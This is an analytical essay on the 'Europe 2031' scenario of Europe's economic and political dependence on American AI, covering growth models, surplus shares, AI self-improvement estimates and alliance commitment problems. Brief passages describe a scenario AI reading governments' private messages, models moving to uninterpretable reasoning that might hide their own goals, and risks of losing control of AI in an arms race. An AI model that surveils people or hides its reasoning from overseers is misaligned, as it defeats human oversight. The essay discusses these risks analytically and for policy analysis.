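By 2030 AI systems learn from the work they do. After six weeks at a consultancy, Atlas's newest model writes in the firm's style and can identify which clients take bad news badly. European firms with less AI and more staff lose business to American competitors and stop hiring graduates. Caroline's younger brother, who has a master's degree in logistics, cannot find work and moves back in with their parents.

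France can no longer balance its budget. Welfare spending nears pandemic levels, corporate tax revenue falls by 9 percent, and debt service reaches 10 percent of the budget and later exceeds 12 percent. Rating agencies downgrade Italy, Spain and Greece. Depositors move their savings north, and Chinese state funds offer loans to Portugal, Greece and Spain. The American government also faces protests, but it can pay for job guarantees and cash transfers out of AI-driven growth, which illustrates Leicht's argument that the fiscal protections stop at the American border.

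Atlas, now worth $13 trillion, wants factories to build robots in, so it offers to buy Germany's largest carmaker, whose market value has fallen 80 percent to €18 billion. Berlin blocks the sale. Within 72 hours the White House announces very high tariffs on European cars, and three weeks later the two sides announce a "partnership" that gives the German state 20 percent and Atlas operational control. American buyers acquire other robotics, aerospace and toolmaking companies in the same way.

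In March 2031 the American vice president calls the leaders of the Netherlands, Germany and France about ASML. Washington wants to put the company into a Dutch-American holding company and have the controlling vote over its output, customers and technology transfer. In return it offers investment and annual cash payments to European citizens, starting at perhaps €100 per person and growing with American AI profits. If Europe refuses, the whole region will lose access to American AI.

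Paying each of the EU's roughly 450 million people €100 a year would come to about €45 billion annually, well under 1 percent of Atlas's value. The payment could grow, but to get it, Europeans would have given up their best means of enforcing it. China also threatens to restrict rare earths and robots if the Dutch sign. In Washington, six European leaders argue over whether to accept, side with Beijing or refuse both. They do not know that the Americans' AI has infiltrated their communications and can tell its users what each of them fears most.

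The main story stops before the leaders decide, although Schaefer describes the ending as a surrender in which Europe loses ASML. In an epilogue set in 2034, Caroline says Europe "screwed up royally with ASML", which suggests a bad outcome without specifying it.

### Who escapes

Britain does fairly well, and handles the change better than most EU countries, which surprises many people in the story. It has unrestricted access to American models because it belongs to the Five Eyes, and being outside the EU, it can make its own agreements with Washington. Some of the brother's friends talk of moving there. The Nordic countries have built their own data centres, which gives them something to bargain with, and they form a coalition without Brussels.

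The Netherlands is the only EU member in the top tier. France and Germany, with much larger economies, send ministers to Washington to ask for the same status and come back without it. Juijn and colleagues do not explain the choice, but apart from the Five Eyes, every country they name in that tier matters to the chip supply chain. Dutch firms have a lot to lose from a fight over the rule, and the Dutch government votes against retaliation. The privilege does not last, and the threat of 2031 covers the Netherlands along with the rest of the region.

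How Europeans fare in the scenario depends on whether their governments belong to the right alliance or control something Americans want. A Norwegian or British worker may live much as before, while a Spanish graduate faces unemployment and a government that cannot borrow.

### The remedies and their critics

Europe 2031's main remedy is to build far more compute in Europe. In the epilogue, Caroline says Europe could have reached 15 or perhaps 20 percent of the world's total within five years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) puts world capacity at about 370 gigawatts in 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. On present plans, Europe would have nearly 21 gigawatts of that, slightly above 5 percent. To reach 15 percent, governments would create special zones, cut permitting from two years to three months and reuse the sites of old power plants. American companies would build much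 of the capacity. Europe 2031 expects the American share to fall by about 9 percentage points as a result, and expects that Washington would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosted so much of the American industry's hardware.

Frederike Kaltheuner calculated that fifteen percent would take 55 gigawatts, which would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024. Because chips are scarce, Kaltheuner argues, Europe would also have to outbid Virginia and the Gulf states with tax breaks and looser environmental rules. And since the plan assumes demand for American models, Europe would at best be well equipped but still dependent on them. Von Thun thinks the policy would make dependence more likely. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that it would create a false sense of security, and proposed investing in lithography,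 chip packaging and specialised models instead.

Juijn replied that few European firms can build data centres on this scale. In the worst case, he said, Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres, but only those on European soil. This is a fair answer as long as compute is scarce, because losing the capacity would hurt the owners. But cutting the power would also shut down the AI that European hospitals and banks were using. The owners could also withdraw their models first, leaving Europe with excellent chips but no comparable models to run on them.

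Juijn and colleagues also oppose the alternative of giving public money to Mistral, the French developer closest to the frontier. In Europe 2031 (2026), their summary of the scenario, they consider it unlikely that Europe can still compete seriously in large language models such as Mistral's.

The second proposal is a coalition of the Netherlands, Germany, France, Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each has something the AI industry needs, and together they could ask for secure access or safer models. The main objection comes from the story, in which Japan and South Korea refuse to help the Dutch in 2028 because they fear losing American protection. Starting earlier might make the coalition stronger, but both countries already depend on that protection.

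The remaining economic proposals follow more directly from the growth gap. Denmark lets firms dismiss workers fairly easily and gives those workers income support and retraining. Europe 2031 argues that similar rules elsewhere in Europe would let firms reorganise around AI without abandoning the people they no longer need. Its summary also recommends concentrating on robotics and industrial AI, where Europe still has factories and expertise, and screening foreign takeovers. In the story, the public research institute does good work on AI for robots until Atlas hires away four of its best researchers. Research funding would therefore need to come with a way of keeping the results in Europe.

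Other critics reject the race itself. An essay on the National University of Singapore's AI website objects that the scenario accepts Silicon Valley's view of progress as a single track, on which everyone must want more compute and looser regulation. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, argues that Europe needs the most useful models, which may not be the most powerful ones. A hospital can probably summarise patient records with a model that is 18 months old, but that model may not be enough for its security team if attackers have a newer one. Caudron's advice suits a Europe where most work is like summarising records, but Juijn and colleagues describe one where much of the work, like security, requires models as good as those of rivals.

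### What the story needs

In this scenario, the United States never merges its AI companies into a single national project. At least five compete, and three very large ones remain in 2031. Competition doesn't help Europeans, because one government licenses all the companies. This weakens the hope that having several AI operators to choose from would protect outsiders. Choice would protect them only if the operators answered to different governments and Europeans were willing to use them. Chinese models exist in 2029, but European firms with compliance departments will not use them.

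The scenario also does not require superintelligence. In March 2031 Chinese leaders still fear that it is coming, and China leads in robots, so the United States does not have a decisive strategic advantage. Europe becomes dependent anyway. The warning therefore applies to more possible futures, but the scenario offers little guidance on what an aligned superintelligence would do for Europeans.

Whether people can control the AI gets much less attention. In August 2028 the leading models switch from reasoning in English to reasoning in long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. Safety researchers worry that the systems might be pursuing their own goals, and EU regulators are too busy to intervene. Nothing comes of it, and six years later people still seem to be in charge. Europe 2031 says on its About page that there is a serious chance of AI going badly wrong, and that it deliberately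 sets most of this aside to focus on sovereignty. That is a reasonable choice for a short book about Europe, but by 2031 one of these systems is reading the private messages of several governments, and readers have to take it on trust that the system obeys the White House.

Kaltheuner's complaint about the chain of assumptions has some force here, but some of the assumptions matter more than others. German carmakers fail because of Chinese competition, and that part of the scenario could happen with very little AI. The shortage of compute matters most, since it gives Washington a reason to ration and removes the companies' reason to object. If chips were plentiful in 2029, Atlas would be fighting to keep a quarter of its customers. Europe 2031 predicts that growth in AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML's most advanced machines are hard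 to make. Capacity would still have grown more than tenfold in five years, so demand would have to grow even faster for the shortage to last.

Europeans and Americans share responsibility for the decline. European governments choose procurement rules that leave public bodies exposed to hackers, and European firms forbid good tools. Americans choose the licensing rule, the tariffs and the ultimatum. Without the American decisions, Europe would probably still have slow growth, rigid firms and expensive debt, but these are familiar problems that its own voters could do something about.

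### The record so far

Within two days of the scenario's publication, the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its new Fable model. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, notes that the scenario had projected such an event for 2029. The coincidence drew much attention to the scenario, which Juijn and colleagues say came up in informal talks between British and German officials.

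The 2026 order is good evidence that Washington is willing to cut off allies and that, if anything, "Europe 2031" dates such a move too late. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario, in which a 2029 rule rations inference across all American providers because compute is scarce, and harms Europe because Europeans have reorganised their businesses around American agents. The 2026 order covered only one company's model, so it doesn't test either step.

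The events that "Europe 2031" sets in August and September 2026 are mostly decisions by politicians, such as the chancellor's journey, the Strasbourg summit and the proposal for European-only software. Whether they happen as described is a poor test of the scenario, because its argument would survive a summit in another city or another year. The scenario's omissions are a better test. Caudron describes growing unrest around the world after a series of AI incidents that came to light from the summer of 2026, but the scenario has no such incidents in those months. Its first wave of public anger at the AI companies comes in 2027, over criminals who misuse a published model.

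The scenario may also be changing the future it describes. Kaltheuner wrote on July 16 that in a matter of weeks the discussion among European elites had moved from achieving sovereignty to securing access to American frontier models, whatever the terms. In the scenario, Europe's leaders make the opposite mistake that autumn. If the real leaders avoid that mistake by signing whatever American companies offer, Europe could become just as dependent as it does in the scenario.

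## Growth theory: could one country outgrow the rest, and who would keep the gains?

*Europe 2031* gives no calculation for the gap it describes between American and European growth. Economists and other researchers have tried to estimate how far AI could push countries apart economically, and how much of the money from AI would go to the countries that sell it. Their answers to the first question range from a difference of about 0.3 percent after ten years to one country producing nearly everything.

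### How a country's share changes

If every economy grows at the same rate, each keeps its share of world output, even if that rate is 30 percent a year. A country's share rises only when its economy grows faster than the rest of the world's.

The United States produces 25.1 percent of world output, according to Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). That is about a third of the combined output of all other countries. To reach a 99 percent share, American output would have to be 99 times theirs, which means growing about 297-fold relative to them. The table shows how long that would take at various constant growth rates.

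| US growth per year | Growth elsewhere | Years until the US has half | Years until it has 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | never | never |
| 3.8% | 1.6% | 51 | 266 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 87 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 24 |
| 100% | 3% | 2 | 9 |

The second row uses the growth rates that *Europe 2031* gives for the United States and Europe in 2028, and applies the European rate to the rest of the world. At those rates, the United States would not become dominant within the lifetime of anyone alive today. Dominance within a generation requires growth of around 30 percent a year, which no large economy has sustained. Even China at its fastest averaged about 10 percent a year over a few decades, and it was copying existing technology.

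In the 30 percent case, the rest of the world doubles its output while American output grows about 600-fold. A country that started with the same income per person as the United States would end up with about a three-hundredth of the American level, even though its people would be twice as rich as before.

### Growth that speeds itself up

The table assumes that American growth jumps to a high rate and stays there, while growth elsewhere stays low. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who also wrote the newsletter post on middle powers, gives a reason why such a gap might open by itself. Today an economy can invest its output in machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could turn output into labour, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy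 got bigger.

In ordinary exponential growth, output Y follows dY/dt = gY, so the growth rate is always g. Davidson's graphs instead use dY/dt = aY², so the growth rate is aY and doubles when the economy doubles in size. Starting from Y₀, output after t years is Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t), which reaches infinity when t = 1/(aY₀).

Suppose one bloc starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and the smaller bloc initially grows by 3 percent a year.

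| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.43 | 78% |
| 15 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |
| 16.5 | 200 | 1.98 | 99% |

Shortly afterwards, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite, by which time the smaller bloc's has exactly doubled. Real output can't become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point. But if it holds for long enough, a modest initial lead becomes overwhelming, even though both blocs have the same technology and neither attacks the other.

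The result depends heavily on how strong the feedback is. If output Y grows at a rate proportional to Y^1.5 instead of Y^2, the smaller bloc's output has grown almost 12-fold by the time the larger bloc's reaches infinity. With a power of 1.1, it has grown more than 500 billion-fold. Both blocs would run into physical limits long before then, and the smaller one might never fall very far behind. So faster-than-exponential growth would make one country dominant only if the feedback is strong.

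Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. He says that one country could come to make up nearly all of the world economy by outgrowing the rest only if output eventually doubled every couple of years. He finds such rapid growth plausible, and thinks that with the best possible technology both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure might double within weeks.

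### Trade and copying

The equation treats each country as if it did not trade. Countries that trade can use what the others make, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. Suppose the United States produces a quarter of world output and every country gets the same AI at once. The other countries could trade with one another and outgrow the United States. A country that wants to outgrow everyone else therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

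Davidson thinks the United States could outgrow the rest of the world. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25 percent to about 73 percent. The share itself could not rise eightfold, because it would exceed 100 percent.

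This threshold matters only if other countries have comparable AI. Without it, they would keep growing at about 3 percent, and even a small country with AI could eventually outgrow them, as in the first table. So whether foreigners can use or copy the technology matters more than how large the United States is at the start.

The United States also cannot make everything it needs. Davidson imagines it having to rediscover everything ASML knows before it could produce more chips. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the American share of world output would stay the same. An economy that doubled every year would recover from such a loss in about 19 months. The American government could threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or gradually reduce its reliance on other countries.

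Copying is a bigger obstacle. The leading country has to discover new technologies, while the others can copy them, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, with a graph of how performance rose with computing time, made similar systems easier to build. Foreigners can also learn by taking apart a robot or a chip. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. That would lower American output but raise America's future share of world output. Davidson doubts Americans would accept this to dominate other democracies, unless a small group had seized power.

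Keeping secrets might become easier, however. If AI systems did all the research inside a data centre, there might be no employees who could take the important ideas to a rival or pass them to a foreign government. Davidson is more uncertain about copying than about any other part of his argument. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop the technology from spreading.

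He thinks this effort would most likely come from the United States and its allies, acting together against authoritarian countries. By Cerutti and colleagues' figures, the United States, the European Union, Switzerland and the other advanced economies together produce about 61 percent of world output, so such a coalition would already be above the threshold. Europeans would then be among the winners, at least at first.

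A democratic coalition that outgrew the rest of the world might later leave some of its own members behind. Davidson describes 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. The United States would have about 41 percent of the democratic coalition's economy, so it could not immediately outgrow the other members if they stuck together and had the same AI. It could do so later if its share rose above half. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the coalition together, and Europeans who joined would be relying on this.

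### Physical limits and space

Faster growth on Earth would eventually run into limits on energy, materials and what technology can do. The leader would then stop growing and the others could catch up, so even a very large lead would be temporary.

The exception is a country that uses its lead to take permanent control of resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could be far richer than any country limited to Earth. If countries divided the solar system in proportion to their output at the time, a country with 90 percent of output would get 90 percent of the resources, and the others could never catch up by copying it. If the first to arrive could take everything, even a smaller lead might be enough. Davidson doesn't know which is more likely. In *AI 2027*, two AIs negotiate the division in July 2028, long before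 growth on Earth reaches its limits.

A single company could in theory also outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. It would also need a monopoly on frontier AI for that long and a government that did not intervene. Davidson originally thought the company was unlikely to succeed, because he estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, so nine doublings would take about nine years. He later added that capital might double faster if AI had first greatly improved its own software, but he still considers it unlikely that a company would outgrow the world.

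### Who keeps the money

The users of a technology can gain much more from it in total than its inventors do. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus for American businesses outside farming since the Second World War. Innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the total surplus, the combined benefit of their innovations to buyers and sellers. Their advantage then eroded, so they kept only about 2.2 percent overall. Nearly all of the rest went to customers.

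Suppose all companies selling frontier AI are American, all their profits stay in the United States, and their customers are spread around the world in proportion to today's economic output. Americans would then receive all of the sellers' share of the surplus and a quarter of the customers' share.

| Sellers keep | Americans get, in total |
|---|---|
| 2.2% | 27% |
| 7% | 30% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% |
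| 90% | 93% |

If AI is like the innovations that Nordhaus studied, Americans would get a share of the gains only slightly larger than their present share of world output. They would get most of the gains only if sellers kept more than a third of the surplus, about 15 times the share that innovators have kept in the past.

In Davidson's example of how the gains might reach Europe, an American AI teaches German workers to build better machines, such as robots, in their existing factory. Most such factories and workers are outside the United States, as Davidson also argued in the Forethought newsletter. If several AI companies offer similar services, they compete on price, and the German firm keeps most of the gain. If only one does, it can charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain. Either way, the factory is in Germany, so the German government has something to tax.

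Current evidence fits the optimistic view that customers get most of the value from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says AI companies' revenue is probably only a small share of the value they create. It cites online experiments that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and the total was much larger than what the companies earn. But it says outside investors pay for most of the leading companies' spending. Prices could rise once those investors want their money back, so customers may be getting an unusually large share of the value today.

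Investors have previously overestimated how much of the gains innovators would keep. Nordhaus calculated that the rise of about $6 trillion in the value of technology companies between 1995 and 2000 would make sense if entrepreneurs could keep 90 percent of the surplus from much faster productivity growth. High share prices for AI companies are therefore weak evidence that those companies will keep most of the gains.

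AI could break the historical pattern in three ways. The simplest is for the government to merge the AI companies, as it largely does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Foreigners would then face a single seller, which could also refuse to sell for political reasons.

A shortage would have a similar effect even with many sellers. Competition lowers prices when companies can supply more, but if there are too few chips to meet demand, customers bid against one another until the price drives some of them away. The owners of the chips keep the difference between that price and their costs. Some of the money might also go to Europe, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that limit how many chips can be produced. Whether ASML could raise its prices would depend on how free it was to choose its customers.

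The most lasting change would come from robots. A German factory is valuable to an AI company because the company cannot easily replace it. If robots could build more robots and new factories anywhere, the old factory's owners and skilled workers would lose most of their bargaining power. Davidson expects the first advanced robots to come mostly from factories outside the United States, and each generation to build the next one nearby, so production could stay spread around the world. But he also asks whether American companies might gradually buy the factories, or tell their AIs not to help foreigners copy the technology. If Americans owned the robots in Germany, the profits would go to Americans even though the factories were in Germany.

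This makes the historical estimate more useful for the early years than for later ones. An AI that could supply both ideas and labour would leave other people with much less to sell.

### Estimates of the gap between countries

In an IMF study, Cerutti and colleagues modelled how AI might affect the world economy by making each region more productive. The size of a region's gain depends on how many of its people work in jobs that AI can affect, how well prepared it is in skills, infrastructure and regulation, and whether it has access to the technology. In services and other sectors that trade little across borders, for example, 67 percent of American workers have highly exposed jobs, compared with 60 percent in the EU and Switzerland. The model gives the following increases in output after ten years, compared with a world without the AI gains.

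| Region | High-growth case | Low-growth case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The United States gains about 1 percent on the EU over a decade in the high-growth case, and about 0.3 percent in the low-growth case. Either gap would be hard to notice. Poor countries, whose workers do more farming and manual labour, fall furthest behind.

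But the model cannot really test the claim about a European underclass. Its overall productivity gains are assumptions based on studies of generative AI, with American productivity rising by 4.3 percent over ten years in the high case. The model also leaves out unemployment and foreign ownership, so it excludes the possibility that American investors might buy European industry and take the profits home.

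The paper's limited-access scenario halves productivity gains only in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China, leaving their output about 1 percentage point lower on average. Europe keeps full access. If Europe lost access to the same extent and suffered in proportion, its gain of 4.4 percent might fall to between 2 and 3 percent. That loss would be noticeable but very small compared with Davidson's scenario, because the model assumes a technology that makes workers slightly more productive.

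A later IMF document, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), considers more powerful AI. It reports the conclusions of a December 2025 workshop that the IMF held with a University of Virginia research initiative on transformative AI led by the economist Anton Korinek. About 50 IMF staff and outside experts discussed a world in which AI could do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In one scenario, regulation, public resistance and a lack of infrastructure slow the spread of AI. In the other, it spreads quickly, many people lose their jobs, and a few large AI companies become very powerful.

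The participants expected advanced economies to gain more than others in both scenarios. They singled out the United States as the home of the main AI providers, and warned of a "winner-take-most" pattern in which profits go to the countries and companies that use AI most intensively. But they expected growth to be held back by shortages of energy and equipment, and by tasks that need a person to be physically present. If nine tenths of a job comes to take almost no time but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job becomes at most ten times faster.

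These are workshop participants' opinions, and the document has no new evidence on the gap between America and Europe, only the earlier figures from Cerutti and colleagues. The discussion still suggests that economists who take advanced AI seriously worry about concentrated profits even when they do not expect explosive growth.

### How fast AI is improving itself

The speed of AI progress matters because a slow leader gives others time to copy it. The most extreme scenarios assume that AI will speed up AI research.

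Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether this is already happening. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if companies add no more researchers or chips. Better training methods make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research produces better training methods. Acceleration can sustain itself only if this loop is strong enough. To find its strength, they multiply three quantities.

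1. The return to research. Training methods have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set this at 1.
2. The increase in research effort from a more capable model. This is the least certain of the three.
3. The increase in capability from more efficient training. They estimate this at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score.

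Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the result is greater than 1. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no gain when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, their productivity rose by about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. To reach it, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

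The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate by Anson Ho, in which the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. If so, and if research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they observed. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

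Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote a note about their result for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to the paper, the loop also seems to be getting stronger. A government should therefore not treat the 9 percent figure as a safety margin.

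*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which sharing improvements between organisations can make the whole field accelerate by itself, even if each organisation's own self-improvement loop is too weak to do so alone. Davidson's analysis assumes that a country loses some sales when it blocks the spread of technology. If this model is right, keeping discoveries secret could also slow the country's own progress along with its rivals'.

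An acceleration in AI research might not reach the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to get much better soon at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, than at everything people pay for. The acceleration could also stall. If training a model takes two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls only by about half until someone improves the other step. A narrow acceleration would make it harder for the United States to outgrow the world, since that requires factories, robots and services as well as better software. But it could still give the United States a large lead in an area such as hacking, and so make Europe dependent even if European incomes stayed close to American ones.

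So far AI's effect on the economy is small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. Barhoumi and colleagues see little sign in interest rates that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon. If they did, people would want to borrow against their future wealth, and real interest rates would rise. Neither executives nor investors are acting as if 30 percent growth were close, though both could easily be wrong about a technology that changes this quickly.

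Forecasts about AI research differ widely. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective compute, which combines chips with better training methods, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. The two questions differ, since an AI could build its successor without making progress three times as fast. But a European government that accepted Clark's estimate would have about two years to prepare, while one that accepted the superforecasters' estimate might reasonably spend its money on something else.

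## Whether allies could hold the United States to a bargain

If Clark's estimate is right, European governments have too little time to build their own superintelligence, but they may have time to make a deal. They could offer the United States chips, data centres or diplomatic support in return for lasting access to its best models. The United States would have to keep its promise after it no longer needed its allies' help.

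### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is pessimistic about such deals. It models what superpowers and middle powers would do if AI improved quickly and no international agreement stopped them from developing dangerous systems. It assumes that access to AI capability determines nearly everything else. Once AI does most AI research, the country whose AI is best at research also improves fastest, so its lead can only grow. It can turn that lead into military power, and eventually into a decisive strategic advantage.

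On these assumptions, the superpowers race, and the race can end in three ways. One superpower may win and dominate the world permanently. A superpower that sees itself losing may attack its rival's AI programme while it still can, starting a major war. Or people may lose control of the AI, which could end in human extinction.

Middle powers can't do much about this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by refusing to supply it, but the superpower could probably build its own supply chain within a few years. Countries with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but AI research has no obvious line to draw, like a border that an army crosses, and a government can't carry out a nuclear threat gradually.

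A middle power can still ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the Vassal's Wager. For Europeans who back the United States, four things then have to go right.

1. The United States is the first to build overwhelmingly capable AI.
2. Its developers keep control of that AI.
3. It avoids a war with its rivals.
4. It respects its allies' sovereignty, although it has the power not to.

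Europeans control none of these, and trying harder for the first makes the next two less likely. A country that hurries has less time to check that its AI is safe, and its rivals have more reason to attack as it gets closer to winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that the assumptions behind an American race also make the race self-defeating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in an arms race. An ally that helps the United States go faster may therefore be reducing its own chances of a good outcome.

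Even if the first three things go right, the "vassals" would have "absolutely no recourse" against anything the United States did. Sanctions would barely affect an economy that could make everything itself, the allies' armies would face far better weapons, and nobody could enforce a court ruling against the United States.

Much of this conclusion follows from the definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which already rules out effective punishment. The claim is therefore true if such an advantage arises, but is of little use to allies if it doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate suggests that AI does not yet speed up its own research enough for its progress to keep accelerating, though they were far from sure. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that uncertainty over whether superintelligence is feasible may last until it is too late for governments to agree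 on anything.

Allies could lose bargaining power even if AI progressed more slowly. If companies based in the United States or China used weaker AI to automate large parts of a middle power's economy, its government would still lose much of its diplomatic leverage.

### How long a promise lasts

The fourth condition raises what political scientists call a commitment problem. A country has one when it wants to make a promise now, but everyone can see that it will later have good reason to break it.

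Suppose the United States promises an ally access to its best AI. The United States would gain 1 unit by breaking the promise, perhaps because American firms could use the computing power instead. The ally can respond by withholding chips and closing its market, which would make the United States lose 8 units. But the United States needs the ally less each year, so this loss halves annually.

| Years since the promise | Gain from breaking it | Cost of breaking it | Better choice for the United States |
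|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | keep it |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | keep it |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | keep it |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | no difference |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | break it |

The promise is self-enforcing for only three years. After that, the ally depends on American goodwill. The promise could then fail even if the officials who made it were sincere, because they may have left office.

Suppose breaking a promise to an ally is worth B to the United States, and the ally can respond by imposing a loss that starts at C and halves every h years. The United States then has reason to keep the promise for h × log₂(C/B) years. If B is 1 and the loss halves every year, a starting loss of 8 protects the promise for three years, and doubling it to 16 adds only one more. If the loss started at 8 but halved every two years, the promise would last six years. An ally should therefore worry more about becoming replaceable than about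 the size of its threat.

How long the promise lasts depends partly on economic growth. Suppose the cost an ally can impose grows in proportion to its economy, and Americans judge that cost as a share of their own economy. That share halves each year only if the American economy doubles each year relative to the ally's. At the growth rates in *Europe 2031*, halving would take about 32 years and the promise would last nearly a century. The problem is urgent only if growth becomes explosive or the United States quickly replaces what its allies supply.

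The example also assumes that the United States wants to break its promise. If Americans gained nothing by breaking it, or cared enough about their reputation, allies would not need to enforce the promise. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) casts doubt on reputation as a safeguard, at least in the extreme case where a country could gain a decisive advantage by breaking its word, because that country would have little to fear afterwards from sanctions or a damaged reputation.

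The same paper gives a reason to make deals early. Suppose the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of winning everything. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. If each side values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth only 100 guaranteed units, the square root of 10,000 × 1. Both sides would much rather agree in advance to take 5,000 each, but once one has clearly pulled ahead, it has no reason to share.

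Europe might affect which of the two contestants wins, although it isn't one of them. Suppose that, in the same example, allied help raised the American chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. The United States could then promise its allies up to 78 percent of the winnings and be no worse off than without them, because it values a 60 percent chance of 2,154 units as much as a 50 percent chance of 10,000. No real government would give up that much. But the calculation shows why allies should bargain while the outcome is uncertain. It also shows why the United States might regret the bargain, because after winning it would have to give 7,846 units to countries whose help it no longer needed.

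### Keeping something the Americans need

In a 2026 newsletter post for Forethought, Davidson replies with a two-stage plan. Middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is improving rapidly, then use it to ensure that superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. He thinks success at either stage would be enough.

He advises them not to develop frontier AI themselves, because catching up would be very hard. He thinks they should instead insist on buying American AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. This advice assumes that the American government, even if selfish, acts on what it stands to gain or lose.

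Allies could get such terms by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access. Leicht recommends the same bargain because American developers are short of sites and electricity, and Washington would hesitate to break a deal if that meant losing computing power Americans had already paid for. The companies might also welcome some independence from Washington. Davidson mentions that the government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company refused to let its AI be used for legal mass surveillance.

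The United Arab Emirates has already made a bargain of this kind. According to Chatham House, it gave up on full technological independence and offered capital, energy and a favourable location. In return it got advanced American models and a place in Stargate, an American programme of AI data centres. Chatham House calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That may be fair today, but its position depends on Americans continuing to need the site. If new data centres elsewhere doubled America's total frontier compute, a host that had 10 percent of it would be left with 5 percent.

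Davidson also recommends using a lot of American AI, so that the companies would lose more revenue if they cut their customers off. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the customers would lose more too. If sellers kept 7 percent of the benefit, as innovators initially did in Nordhaus's estimate, then in a complete cutoff they would lose 7 of every 100 units and customers would lose 93. The better the deal Europeans get as customers, the more they have to lose in a dispute. They would be safer if they could switch suppliers, which is why Brookings wants middle powers to preserve choice and portability as well as bargaining power.

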